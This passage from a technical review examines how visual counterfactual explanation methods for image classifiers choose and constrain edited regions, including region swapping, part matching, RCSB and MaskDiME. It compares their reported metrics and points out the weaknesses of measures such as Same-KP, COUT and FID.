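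By several measures, the swapped regions in Goyal and colleagues' study were in sensible places. They were inside the bird's outline 97% of the time, and near a keypoint 75% of the time in the original and 80% in the distractor. The best swap fell on the same cell of the original in 78% of cases with different distractors of the same species, but in only 42% with different target species, as one would hope if the explanation depends on the class and not just on the photograph.

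But the two regions showed the same keypoint only 20% of the time. In one published example, the method replaced one bird's head with the other bird's long legs. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this may have been an attempt to turn the bird around. In the original picture, the change covers one compact region on a recognisable part of the bird. It would score well on all the cohesion measures and pass a check against the bird's outline. One can see the mistake only by comparing the original region with its replacement.

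### Do the two regions show the same part?

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, proposed a score for this comparison. Their method also highlights a region in each of two photographs, but it doesn't swap the regions. For the original photograph, it multiplies three attribution maps, and the product is high where the picture supports the predicted class, doesn't support the target class, and makes the classifier confident. It does the same for a photograph of the target class with the two classes' roles reversed, then thresholds both maps. The method never tests whether a change would alter the label, so its output compares two photographs and is not a counterfactual image.

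The part overlap score is the number of parts in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If one region covers the bill and throat and the other covers the throat and breast, they share one of three parts, so the score is 0.33. The score counts only parts that differ sufficiently between the two species, according to the annotations.

SCOUT and region swapping both had low part overlap when each region was very small, about 0.5% of the picture for one network and 2% for another. Overlap ranged from 0.14 to 0.16 for SCOUT and from 0.09 to 0.18 for region swapping. When Wang and Vasconcelos lowered SCOUT's threshold so that the regions covered 10% or 20% of the picture, its part overlap rose to as much as 0.5. They interpret this as a sign that regions of this size match in meaning.

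Larger regions would overlap more because they contain more parts. If both regions covered the whole bird and the same parts were visible in each picture, the score would be 1 even though the explanation would be useless. Wang and Vasconcelos recognise that methods should be compared only at equal region sizes. Interpreting the 0.5 by itself would also require the score for randomly placed regions of the same size.

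Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, changed the region-swap method so that it would prefer to exchange matching parts. They run both photographs through another network, which learnt from pictures without labels and tends to give similar descriptions to the same part of different animals. If uᵢ is its description of cell i in the original and u′ⱼ its description of cell j in the distractor, the match between the two cells is

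s(i, j) = exp(uᵢ · u′ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · u′ₖ / τ)

where the sum runs over all distractor cells k. A small τ makes the score favour the closest match more strongly. The method then picks the swap with the highest value of log(target probability) + λ · log(s), with λ = 0.4 and τ = 0.1. It also searches several distractors at once, so it has more beaks and wings to choose from.

The classifier's own features work badly for the matching step. A bird classifier has learnt to separate different kinds of beak, but matching requires treating them all as beaks.

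Vandenhende and colleagues report two scores based on keypoints. Near-KP measures how often the swapped cells contain a keypoint, and Same-KP how often the two cells of a swap contain the same one. These are their results for the CUB birds with a VGG-16 network:

| Method | Near-KP | Same-KP | Average number of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT, one pair of regions | 68.1% | 18.1% | – |
| Region swapping, first swap only | 67.8% | 17.2% | – |
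| With part matching, first swap only | 73.5% | 39.6% | – |
| Region swapping, until the label changes | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| With part matching, until the label changes | 68.5% | 35.3% | 3.9 |

Without part matching, more than half of the swapped cells contained a keypoint, but only about one swap in twelve replaced a part with the same part. The scores were also lower over all the swaps than for the first one. An explanation that shows only the first swap will therefore look more sensible than the full set of swaps that changed the label.

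The Same-KP score of 8.3% is much lower than the 20% that Goyal and colleagues had reported for the same method. The two groups chose target species differently, but Vandenhende and colleagues still got only 8.6% when they chose them by similarity of attributes, as Goyal's group had. The classifiers and the way of assigning keypoints to regions may also have differed, so Same-KP scores from different papers are hard to compare.

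Even with part matching, all the Same-KP scores in the study are below 40% except one, which is 51.0% for the first swap on a larger set of bird photographs. Vandenhende and colleagues give two reasons in their supplement why the scores look low. First, a keypoint near the border between two cells belongs to only one of them, so choosing the neighbouring cell counts as a miss. Second, a keypoint is a single point near the centre of a part, while a wing may extend over two cells. If the method selects the half of the wing with the keypoint in one picture and the half without it in the other, the swap counts as a miss even though both cells show a wing.

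Both reasons are plausible, and another experiment in the study gives them some support. In it, a detector trained on the keypoint annotations themselves replaced the matching network. With one distractor per picture, Same-KP was 22.2%, compared with 22.0% for the ordinary matching network. Better knowledge of the parts hardly helped, so something else was limiting the score. That could be the keypoints, but also the classifier, since the method favours matching parts but will still exchange a head for a leg if this raises the target probability enough.

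Vandenhende and colleagues say that Near-KP doesn't have these problems. This seems too generous, because a cell with half a wing but no keypoint fails Near-KP too. A low Near-KP also limits Same-KP, since two cells can't share a keypoint unless each contains one. On photographs of dogs, Near-KP was only 37.5% with part matching, so Same-KP, at 16.4%, could not have been high.

With a single distractor, adding the term that matches parts raised Same-KP from 8.3% to 22.0%, but it also raised the average number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8, so the most understandable set of swaps was not the smallest. The average fell to 3.9 only because the full method can copy from several photographs, which means its result may combine the beak of one bird with the wing of another.

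Part-based scores solve some of the problems with cohesion measures. Vandenhende and colleagues treat the left and right eyes as the same part, and do the same for wings and legs. An explanation that swaps both eyes then counts as two swaps of "eye" for "eye", whereas a component count would penalise it for changing two separate places. However, someone has to define and mark the parts. Vandenhende and colleagues did not score their method on other groups of organisms, partly because fungi have no clearly identifiable parts and mammals or insects are too varied for one list of parts. Their method also failed on some unusual-looking birds and on pictures where the relevant part was outside the frame.

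Even when both regions show the same part, such as a wing, the relevant difference could be its colour or its pattern. To name the difference, Vandenhende and colleagues trained classifiers for 77 attributes such as "striped wing" and "yellow belly". Their method detects which parts lie in the swapped cell, estimates how much each attribute of those parts contributes to the decision before and after the swap, and reports the attribute whose contribution changed most. The output is a phrase such as "remove black colour from the throat".

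The named attribute differed between the two species in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% for swaps from Goyal's method and 46.7% for SCOUT's regions. Naming the attribute is the most direct answer to the problem of identical masks, but the test compares the phrase with bird annotations for the species and doesn't check whether the classifier used that attribute. If the classifier had learnt something other than the annotated differences, a faithful phrase could count as wrong.

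### Comparing the change with an outline

Keypoints are sparse, so other researchers compare the change with the full outline of an object. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, build the outline into the search. They object that part matching can exchange two similar pieces of background that have nothing to do with the animal. Their method multiplies an attribution map by a segmentation, a mask of the pixels that belong to the animal. This weighted segmentation is zero outside the animal and high where the classifier's evidence for the original class is strong. The search considers only cells on the animal, starting with those that have the highest values.

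The gains over part matching were small. On the CUB birds with VGG-16, Near-KP rose from 68.5% to 70.3% and Same-KP from 35.3% to 36.5%, while the average number of swaps fell from 3.9 to 3.8. With ResNet-50, Near-KP rose from 60.3% to 61.9%, but Same-KP fell from 30.2% to 29.1%. Keeping the two swapped regions on the animal evidently does little to ensure that they show the same part.

Even the improvement in Near-KP is hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues obtained their outlines by giving a segmentation program the datasets' own keypoints as hints. The annotations that define Near-KP therefore also influenced which cells the method could swap. Outlines made without the keypoints would better separate the metric from the method.

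A similar problem affects *COGENT* (Rząsa, Zabdyr and colleagues, 2026), which explains Sybil, a network that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from a three-dimensional CT scan. *COGENT* rebuilds the scan from many soft blobs called Gaussians, then adjusts each blob's position, size, orientation and brightness until the predicted risk goes up or down. Changing a blob alters a small connected volume, so the edits look less like noise than changes to individual pixels do.

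To measure lesion overlap, Rząsa and colleagues compute how much of the change or attribution map falls on the tumour, relative to a random baseline. They also report how sparse each map is, with higher values for maps concentrated in fewer places:

| Method | Lesion overlap | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| COGENT | 0.2837 | 0.6550 |
| GradCAM | 0.0805 | 0.6568 |
| Saliency | 0.0702 | 0.6182 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0254 | 0.6700 |
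| Kernel SHAP | 0.0134 | 0.2083 |

All the methods below COGENT in the table produce attribution maps. Integrated Gradients has the sparsest map, but its overlap with the tumour is less than a tenth of COGENT's. GradCAM and COGENT are almost equally sparse, but their overlaps differ by a factor of 3.5. These measurements show that a sparse map can have its high values in the wrong place. Sparseness isn't quite the same as cohesion, because it doesn't depend on whether the high values lie next to each other.

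The table is much weaker evidence that COGENT finds the tumour by itself. Before the search begins, the method discards every blob outside the tumour mask, so only blobs in that region can change. The attribution maps had no such restriction. A high overlap is therefore partly a result of the restriction, and it can't show that Sybil relies on the tumour more than on the rest of the lung. Running the same search on all the blobs would test that.

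A radiologist also rated COGENT's changes, judging that they weakened the signs of malignancy in 40% of cases, strengthened them in 20%, and made no clinical difference in the other 40%. Since the method can aim for a higher or a lower risk, stronger signs aren't necessarily a failure. But the neutral cases suggest that a change can be on the tumour and alter the prediction without showing a doctor anything relevant.

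Checks on edited images come closest to the missing comparison between a spatial measure and human judgement. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in words. For example, if a model's explanation for identifying a racket cites the strings, the researchers use an image editor to replace them with a solid surface, then ask the model again. This works only if the editor changed the strings and left the rest of the picture mostly unchanged.

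An automatic check tests whether the edit stayed in place. One program finds the object in the picture, another outlines it, and the check widens the outline slightly. The outline comes from the edited picture if the object was added, and from the original if it was changed or removed. Choosing the picture this way handles the shortened bill, where the relevant pixels show different things before and after. The check aligns the two pictures and marks each pixel whose colour, edges or local structure changed noticeably. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and less than 30% of those outside did.

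These limits are generous. Suppose a bird covers 8,000 pixels of a 200-by-200-pixel photograph. An edit could change just over 800 pixels on the bird and nearly 9,600 in the background and still pass, even though about 92% of the changed pixels would be outside the bird. Passing the check therefore doesn't mean that a change is localised. The limits may have to be loose because image editors often alter the whole picture slightly.

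Ding and colleagues compared the check with the judgements of two people on 128 edits. It agreed with one of them on 89.8% and with the other on 95.3%, while the two people agreed with each other on 86.7%. Most of the edits were valid, which makes high agreement easier to reach. One annotator accepted at least 100 of the 128 and the other at least 112, so a check that approved everything would have agreed with them on at least 78% and 87.5%. The real check agreed more often than that. The annotators judged whether each edit was a valid version of the requested change, not whether a more compact change was easier to understand.

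## Does confining the change to one region make the explanation clearer?

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) starts with a photograph of a jay that a classifier labels correctly. An earlier diffusion method edited the photograph so that the classifier labelled it "bulbul", another songbird. The result looks realistic, but the edit altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. A viewer can't tell which of these changes affected the label, and will probably pick the one that seems most plausible.

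Sobieski and colleagues' remedy is to restrict changes to one region of the picture, which a person or a program marks before the search begins. They made one counterfactual image of the jay by editing only the head and another by editing only the body. The classifier labelled both "bulbul". They argue that a viewer can be certain that the new label comes from the head in the first image and from the feathers in the second.

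### Filling in a region under the classifier's guidance

Let x* be the original picture and R a mask that is 1 where pixels may change and 0 elsewhere. A counterfactual image x must receive the target label and also satisfy

(1 − R) · x = (1 − R) · x*

so every pixel outside the region keeps its exact value. A distance penalty only discourages changes there, whereas this condition forbids them.

Sobieski and colleagues treat the task as inpainting, which means filling a missing part of a picture so that it fits the rest. Their method, RCSB, works as follows:

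1. Mix the content of the region with random noise. A setting τ controls the mixture, so at τ = 0.6 the region starts as 60% noise and 40% original.
2. Let a generative network, trained to complete partly masked pictures, estimate what the finished picture would look like.
3. Run the classifier on this estimate and compute how the region would have to change to raise the probability of the target class.
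4. Adjust the region in that direction, move it part of the way towards the network's estimate, and repeat. The default is 100 rounds.

The generative network is an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, which learns to turn one kind of picture directly into another, in this case a picture with a hole into a complete one. The area around the hole stays intact throughout, whereas an ordinary diffusion model adds noise to the whole picture and leaves the classifier little usable image content in the early rounds.

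The noise inside the region still makes the results worse. When Sobieski and colleagues ran the classifier on the noisy picture itself, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) was 46.4 in a test that turned zebras into horses and vice versa. Running it on the estimate of the finished picture instead lowered the FID to 27.5. Smoothing and rescaling the classifier's gradients, and starting from a mixture instead of pure noise, lowered it to 16.1.

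The researchers also chose a generator trained on the same images as the classifier. Stable Diffusion, a popular alternative, was trained on about 5 billion images, compared with about 1 million for the classifier. A generator trained on so many more images might add features that were absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier's response to those features would be weak evidence of how it normally classifies images.

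### Where the region comes from

The region can come from an attribution map. Sobieski and colleagues computed one for a photograph that a ResNet50 had labelled "squirrel", and the highest values lay around the animal's head. But the 5% of pixels with the highest values were scattered over the picture.

They then divided the picture into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, added up the absolute values in each cell, and kept the highest-scoring cells until these covered 5% of the area. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, that is about 13 of the 256 cells. This region covered only the squirrel's head. Summing works because a cell with several strong neighbouring pixels gets a higher total than a cell with one strong pixel and 255 weak ones.

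The region's outline is tidy partly because the grid prevents any piece from being smaller than 256 pixels. The chosen cells do not have to touch, so the "region" may be several separate patches.

The main experiments used much finer cells (4 by 4 pixels) and let the edit cover 10%, 20% or 30% of the picture, so the region in the squirrel example is not typical of those behind the main results. However, coarser cells seem to change the label about as often. With 16-pixel cells and 10% of the area, RCSB changed the label of 94.3% to 97.2% of the zebra and horse pictures, depending on the other settings, compared with 94.7% for the main version with 4-pixel cells.

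The choice of attribution method mattered more. Sobieski and colleagues tried 11 methods, allowing changes to 20% of the picture each time. Occlusion (86.0%), GradCAM (87.1%) and LIME (88.4%), which score patches or larger areas, had the lowest flip rates (another name for validity). Saliency, which uses the raw gradient at each pixel, had the highest, at 98.4%. RCSB edits the picture using the classifier's gradients, so it probably works best where those gradients are large. Those places may not be ones a person would recognise as one part of the animal.

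### Does COUT favour a small region?

The main comparison has three tasks, each with about 2,000 ImageNet pictures and run in both directions: zebra and sorrel (a chestnut horse), cheetah and cougar, and Egyptian and Persian cat. ACE, LDCE and DVCE are earlier diffusion methods that don't fix a region in advance. Each entry gives the FID, COUT and flip rate:

| Method | Zebra, sorrel | Cheetah, cougar | Egyptian, Persian cat |
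|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (l2 version) | 67.7 / −0.25 / 81.0% | 74.1 / 0.12 / 95.0% | 107.3 / 0.34 / 97.0% |
| LDCE (classifier version) | 84.2 / −0.06 / 88.0% | 71.0 / 0.51 / 100% | 102.7 / 0.52 / 99.0% |
| DVCE | 33.1 / −0.21 / 57.8% | 46.9 / 0.49 / 99.0% | 46.6 / 0.60 / 98.5% |
| RCSB, 30% of the area | 13.0 / 0.70 / 99.7% | 30.2 / 0.79 / 100% | 41.1 / 0.82 / 100% |
| RCSB, 20% | 9.5 / 0.72 / 97.4% | 23.4 / 0.85 / 99.9% | 31.3 / 0.87 / 100% |
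| RCSB, 10% | 8.0 / 0.74 / 94.7% | 17.2 / 0.92 / 100% | 23.0 / 0.92 / 100% |

RCSB scores much better than the other methods on FID and COUT, but restricting a method to changing a small part of the image gives it an advantage on both metrics.

Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that FID has this problem, because most pixels are still those of a real photograph. In one of their experiments, they kept the region at 10% of the area but moved it away from the pixels that mattered most to the classifier. The FID for zebras and horses improved from 8.0 to as little as 3.6. The edits looked more realistic because they had less effect, and the flip rate fell below 80%.

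COUT, which measures how early the label changes as the most-altered pixels replace the originals, has a built-in preference that one can calculate. Let a be the region's share of the picture, and let p and q be the final probabilities of the target and original classes. Unchanged pixels come last in the order, and inserting them has no effect. Once the share a has been inserted, the picture is already the finished counterfactual image, and the probabilities stay at p and q for the rest of the transition. In the worst case, the target class has a probability of 0 and the original class a probability of 1 until then. With small steps, this gives

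COUT ≥ (1 − a)(p − q) − a

If the classifier ends up fully confident in the target class, COUT can't be lower than 0.8 for a region covering 10% of the image, 0.6 for 20% or 0.4 for 30%, whatever the edit looks like. Without a constraint, the region is the whole image and the lower limit is −1.

The area matters less in practice than these limits suggest. The 20% and 30% versions of RCSB differ only in the permitted area, and COUT is 0.02 to 0.06 lower for the 30% version. The label presumably changes well before the transition has covered the whole region. The 10% version also has stronger guidance from the classifier, so its higher scores are not due to the area alone.

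Another comparison shows that COUT depends little on the quality of the edit. Sobieski and colleagues combined their region selection and guidance with RePaint, an older inpainting method. On zebras and horses, this combination had a poor FID of 63.8 but a COUT of 0.77, higher than any version of RCSB in the table.

A small area isn't necessary for a high COUT either. In Guo and colleagues' test on smiles, the variant without a mask scored higher than the masked one. With the area fixed at 10%, moving the region to less influential pixels lowered RCSB's COUT on zebras and horses from 0.74 to 0.38. COUT therefore partly measures success and confidence. Some of the gap between RCSB and ACE or DVCE on this task probably reflects the many pictures that ACE and DVCE failed to relabel. That explanation works less well for LDCE, which changed 88% of the labels and still had a negative COUT. A fair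 comparison would give every method the same area to edit.

### What the constraint does establish

If two pictures differ only in the jay's head and the classifier labels them differently, the change to the head must have caused the difference in the label. An unconstrained method can't guarantee this, because it may also alter the branch or the caption, and a classifier may respond to changes that people hardly notice.

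The constraint also lets people test a specific idea about the classifier. Sobieski and colleagues used LangSAM, a program that outlines objects named in a text prompt, to restrict the edit to the animal. After they discarded pictures in which the outline covered more than 40% of the image, the edits flipped the label in 98.9% to 99.4% of cases. In a picture of lemons among other fruit, RCSB changed the label to "orange" by editing only the lemons, whereas an unconstrained method tends to alter the other fruit too. The classifier had labelled another photograph, which showed both a volcano and a shore, "volcano". With the edit confined to the shore, the label became "seashore" when the water turned a lighter blue and shapes like stones appeared. A user can learn from this which features the classifier associates with a seashore.

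Confining the change to one region also protects against the generator's faults. Diffusion models often draw hands badly, for instance, and a distorted hand could affect the classifier. In a picture of a snake, the constraint let the generator alter only the animal.

In one study, 13 of 15 participants with a background in machine learning found the constrained images more useful than unconstrained ones from DVCE, mostly because the changes were more localised and easier to interpret. In a second study, 11 other participants looked at five misclassified pictures and their corrected versions. On average, about 80% said they could identify the features that the classifier had missed. Participants were reporting what they felt they understood. The first study also took its constrained examples from the paper's figures, which probably show some of the better results.

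### Why a successful local edit can say little about the original decision

Knowing why the edited picture is a "bulbul" is different from knowing why the original was a "jay". Sobieski and colleagues ran an experiment that makes the difference clear, although they intended it to show how versatile RCSB is. They took freeform masks, which are irregular shapes made for training inpainting models, and assigned them to pictures at random. The classifier had no influence on where the masks lay. These are the flip rates:

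| Area of the mask | Zebra, sorrel | Cheetah, cougar | Egyptian, Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

If edits to almost any region of this size succeed, success in a particular region is weak evidence that the original decision depended on it. Suppose edits to unimportant regions succeed 97% of the time. Even if edits to important regions always succeed, seeing an edit succeed should raise the odds that its region was important by only about 3% (a factor of 1/0.97).

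The masks were not confined to the background, though, and a mask that covers a fifth of a picture will often overlap the animal. In the published examples, RCSB mainly edited these overlaps and left the sky mostly unchanged. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the change can be made in many different parts of an animal.

Sobieski and colleagues also tested regions chosen from less influential pixels. Before choosing each region, they set the highest attribution values to zero so that the selection would no longer favour the strongest pixels. At one setting, only the weakest 40% of pixels kept their values. RCSB still changed the label of 77.7% of the zebra and horse pictures, 93.4% of the cheetahs and cougars, and 93.1% of the cats. Since the method selects whole cells, the region may have contained some of the stronger pixels, and the attribution map may also have misjudged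 which pixels were strong. Even so, RCSB changed most decisions without favouring the pixels that the attribution map rated most influential.

A short calculation shows why this is unsurprising. Let u be the direction in which a small change to the whole picture raises the target score fastest, and let v be the same list of values with every entry outside the region set to zero. Then

u · v = |v|²

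because the entries that remain in v are the same as those in u. The result is positive unless the classifier doesn't respond to the region at all, so a small enough step along v always raises the target score. Luu and colleagues use essentially this argument to justify their own region constraint. They prove that the angle between u and v is always below 90 degrees and can only stay the same or widen as the region shrinks. The cosine of the angle is |v| / |u|. If it is 0.1, a step inside the region raises the score at a tenth of the best possible rate. The search is slower and may stall before the label changes, but very few regions are useless from the start.

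Editing a region can change the label even if that region contributed little to the original decision. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence for "jay" over "bulbul" and labels the image "jay" if the total is positive. The head contributes 1, the body 3 and the branch 1, so the head provides a fifth of the total of 5. Replacing the jay's head with a very typical bulbul's head might change the head's contribution to −6. The total would then be −2, and the label would change. But if the head is covered so that it contributes nothing, the total is 4 and the label stays "jay".

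Some of the regions that Sobieski and colleagues drew by hand fit this pattern. They turned a cat into a tiger by giving a tiger's colouring to either the paws alone or the snout alone. They turned an Arctic fox into a red fox by changing either its ears and muzzle or its paws and stomach. In a picture of two cucumbers, changing one into a zucchini was enough. Because either tiger edit was enough by itself, a viewer who saw only the paws might wrongly conclude that the classifier tells cats from tigers by their feet. Another problem is that the tiger edits add evidence for a new class and needn't remove whatever led the classifier to label the picture "cat".

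In one of the more unusual examples, RCSB replaced a cauliflower with a Maltese dog. The edit is valid and stays inside its region. It shows that the classifier can recognise a Maltese, but shows almost nothing about how the classifier recognised the cauliflower.

Sobieski and colleagues discuss part of this problem in their appendix. They point out that a new red eye might influence the classifier only in combination with features already in the picture. They also warn that a neat region could make people overconfident, and that the classifier may rely on shortcuts that the edit left unchanged. This is much more cautious than the paper's introduction of the jay example, which claims certainty. One can defend the narrower claim that the new head is sufficient for "bulbul" in this picture, as long as everything else stays the same.

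How easily local edits change the label may also depend on the type of network. With the 10% setting, RCSB changed 88.0% to 100% of the labels for five other ordinary networks and a text-guided classifier in the zebra and horse task, but only 36.2% for an adversarially trained ResNet50. Sobieski and colleagues think that better settings would easily improve this result. Alternatively, the robust network may rely on evidence from a larger part of the animal, in which case the high rates elsewhere partly reflect fragile classifiers. But two other robust networks reached 83.6% and 94.0%, so robustness alone can't explain the low figure. Repeating the test on the robust ResNet50 with 20% and 30% of the area, and with several guidance strengths, would help decide between these explanations.

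Comparing edits to several regions is more informative than looking at one successful edit. One could edit regions of equal size until each image reached the same target probability, then compare how strong a change each region needed. Covering each region with neutral content would also show whether the original label depended on it. The zebra and horse results suggest that regions do differ, since the flip rate was 94.7% when the most influential pixels could be edited and fell as low as 77.7% when they could not.

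### Choosing the region before, during or after the edit

ACE, which dates from 2023, finds its region only after a first attempt at the edit. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, begin with an adversarial attack, but they pass the picture through a diffusion model before the classifier sees it. The diffusion model adds a little noise and removes it again, which filters out the fine patterns that normally fool a network. If F is this filter, the search minimises

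L(F(x′)) + λ · d(x′, x)

where L is the classifier's loss for the target class and d is an l1 or l2 distance. The filtered result is a preliminary counterfactual image. ACE subtracts the original from it, widens and thresholds the difference map, and uses the resulting mask for a second edit. Outside the mask, the original picture returns. Inside it, the diffusion model redraws the preliminary change without further guidance from the classifier.

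The second stage worked well on faces. For smiles, it reduced the average number of changed attributes from 3.48 to 2.94, while the flip rate stayed at about 99.8%. It also restored details such as hair that the filter had altered unnecessarily. ACE was much less reliable on ImageNet, where its l1 version changed only 47% of the labels in the zebra and horse task. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that ImageNet classifiers use several factors, including the object's context.

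Luu and colleagues object that ACE's mask follows the largest changes, which may not be the relevant ones. If the diffusion model changes the grass more than the cat, the mask will cover the grass. Their method therefore chooses the region before editing the image, by thresholding a map from Score-CAM. This attribution method weights a network's internal feature maps by their effect on the class score. They then edit the region with Stable Diffusion, setting the gradient to zero everywhere else, which they call pruning.

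For a ResNet50, this changed 98.5% of the labels in the zebra and horse task and all of them in the other two tasks. Raising the threshold shrank the region and raised COUT from 0.79 to 0.84, but it also made 5% of the images invalid, so choosing a threshold by COUT alone would mean choosing the one that failed more often.

Both Luu's region and RCSB's automatic one come from an attribution map for the original class. Such a map shows where the classifier found evidence for "cat", which may not be where a tiger would look most different. The 2026 CLEAR method instead chooses its region by relevance to the target class. This seems better suited to finding an easy way to reach the new label, while a map for the original class is more relevant to why the classifier gave the old one. With either choice, the region still needs to be tested separately.

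Guo and colleagues see a different weakness in preset regions. The mouth changes shape as a smile forms, so a mask drawn for the original mouth may end up in the wrong place. Their method, MaskDiME, draws new masks at every step of the diffusion process, using the classifier's current gradients for the target class. A larger mask controls the noisy picture, and a smaller one inside it controls the estimate of the clean picture, which is used to compute the next gradients. At each step, the method resets everything outside the larger mask to the original picture, with noise added to match that step, so the last of the larger masks determines where the finished picture can differ from the original.

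In the test on smiles, a fixed mask gave an FID of 4.21 and an average of 2.98 changed attributes, compared with 0.71 and 2.78 for the full method. Moving the mask clearly made the images more realistic but only slightly reduced the number of changed attributes. RCSB's flip rates suggest that it can also change shapes despite its fixed region. With the region limited to 10% of the image area, it flipped the classifier's label from pretzel to bagel in 97.2% of cases and from hatchet to hammer in 97.8%.

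MaskDiME's regions may be larger than the initial mask size suggests. For ImageNet, the mask starts with 10% of the pixels, and the method then widens it with a square of 5 by 5 pixels. A solid block of 20 by 20 pixels grows from 400 pixels to 576, while 400 isolated pixels, if far enough apart, grow to 10,000. Widening adds the most when gradients are noisy and spatially inconsistent, which Guo and colleagues say can happen on ImageNet.

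Here are the results of the four methods on zebras and horses:

| Method | What determines the region | FID | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (l2 version) | Difference map of a first edit | 67.7 | −0.25 | 81.0% |
| Luu and colleagues | Attribution map, before the edit | 63.1 | 0.68 | 98.5% |
| RCSB, 10% | Attribution map summed over cells, before the edit | 8.0 | 0.74 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | Gradients, at every step | 32.5 | 0.85 | 99.7% |

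The figures come from different papers, with different image sizes and generators, so small differences between them mean little. They also don't show which method explains the classifier best. A region fixed in advance can test a hypothesis, such as that the label depends on the head. MaskDiME selects its region using gradients towards the target class, so the location mainly shows where changing the image most easily shifts the classifier's prediction.

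Jeanneret and colleagues tested their explanations on unedited photographs of real people. Many of ACE's changes from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed someone before and after frowning, in the same setting, and the classifier's answer changed from "young" to "old". Other edited images suggested that the classifier associated high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. When tested, it labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they weren't, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. These tests used only a few photographs, but they involved no generator and show that a local change found in one set of pictures can predict the classifier's answer in another.

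## What if the decision depends on the background or on the whole image?

Confining a change to one region assumes that the cause of the decision lies within one region. But a classifier might label a street scene "night" because the whole picture is dark, or a landscape "autumn" because of its orange cast. Age shows in the skin, the hair and the outline of a face. A viewer would count a change in darkness, colour cast or age as a single change, although it affects thousands of pixels.

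A limit on distance leaves little room for changes to the whole image. If a search changes every colour value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by the same amount, the ImageNet limits of Boreiko and colleagues would allow only changes too small to turn day into dusk: about 0.3% of the brightness range under l1, 1.8% under l1.5 and 3.1% under l2.

### Searching without a penalty on size

In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) argue that sparsity penalties make it impossible to find counterfactual images with a simple change to a global feature such as lighting. They didn't test this, and whether it is true depends on the penalty.

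Suppose a classifier responds only to the average brightness of a 200-by-200-pixel picture, which has to rise by 0.1 to change the label. A search could brighten all 40,000 pixels by 0.1, or it could turn 4,000 black pixels white. A penalty on the number of changed pixels is ten times as large for the even brightening. An l1 penalty is the same for both, because the l1 distance is 4,000 in each case. An l2 penalty is smaller for the even brightening, which has an l2 distance of 20, compared with about 63 for the white pixels.

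The argument is mostly right for l1 searches on raw pixels, because an l1 search also favours the pixels that most influence a real network. It is weaker when a generative model restricts the search to realistic pictures, which rules out scattered white pixels.

Goldwasser and Hooker's method, Counterfactual Attacks, has no distance term at all. It needs a generator G, which makes a picture from a fairly short list of numbers z:

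1. Find the z for which G(z) is as close as possible to the original picture.
2. Compute how the classifier's output for G(z) responds to each number in z, and move z a little in the direction that raises the output fastest.
3. Repeat until the output reaches a chosen value. G(z) is then the counterfactual image.

A single number in z can affect the whole picture, so changing the lighting needn't be harder than changing the mouth. But the search has no penalty for unnecessary changes, so the result stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops once it reaches the chosen value.

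The first test used handwritten digits and a generator with 64 numbers. A classifier had labelled a 6 as a 0, giving "6" a probability of 0.15. The generator's copy of the digit differed slightly from the original, which raised the probability of "6" to 0.27 before the search began. Over 1,000 steps, the search lengthened the stroke at the top left and raised the probability to 0.70. About a fifth of the total increase therefore came from imperfect copying. A method that redraws the whole picture should be judged against the generator's copy as well as the original.

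The second test used CelebA, which has over 200,000 celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes. Goldwasser and Hooker trained StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network, on these portraits and explained classifiers for youth, attractiveness, gender and smiling. They stopped each search when the classifier's output reached 0.75, or 0.25 if it had started above 0.5. The edits for age were spread over the whole face. One woman got whiter hair and less make-up, and one man got a rounder face and a receding hairline.

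These results show that the method can make global changes, but not that methods with a sparsity penalty would have missed them. Goldwasser and Hooker deliberately left out a broad comparison because they wanted a method that is easy to implement. None of their tests used a classifier known to depend on lighting.

### Few attributes instead of few pixels

If one meaningful change can cover the whole picture, semantic sparsity is a better measure of size than any count of pixels. It belongs to one of three criteria that Bender and colleagues adapt from a list Swartout and Moore drew up in 1993 for expert systems (programs that reason from specialists' rules):

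- *Fidelity* requires a plausible change to which the classifier responds strongly, rather than through an accidental bump in its output.
- *Understandability* requires that only a few features change, in a space that people can interpret.
- *Sufficiency* requires enough information to act on. For this, Bender and colleagues make several different counterfactual images of the same picture. The term has nothing to do with sufficient pixel sets.

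Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), has a separate mechanism for each criterion:

1. Train a second network to imitate the classifier with a smoother output.
2. Add noise to the picture, remove it with a diffusion model, and use the second network to compute a step towards the other class.
3. Reset parts of the picture to their original pixels after every step, and penalise the l1 distance.
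4. Stop when the classifier's label changes.
5. For another counterfactual image, block the changes already used and search again. If the first image removed a bow tie, the next has to keep the bow tie and might remove a hat.

To measure semantic sparsity, Bender and colleagues run both images through a network that outputs a value for each attribute. If Δ is the list of differences, the score is

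1 − (average of |Δ| without its largest entry) / (largest entry of |Δ|)

An edit that changes one attribute scores 1, and an edit that changes all of them equally scores 0. With 40 attributes, an edit can change several and still score high. If ten attributes change equally and the other thirty stay the same, the average change across all the attributes except one of those ten is 9/39 of the largest change, which gives a score of about 77%. On the task of adding or removing smiles, SCE scored 76.3% and ACE 78.9%. Those edits may not have changed ten attributes, because many small shifts would give the same score, but the scores don't show that only the smile changed.

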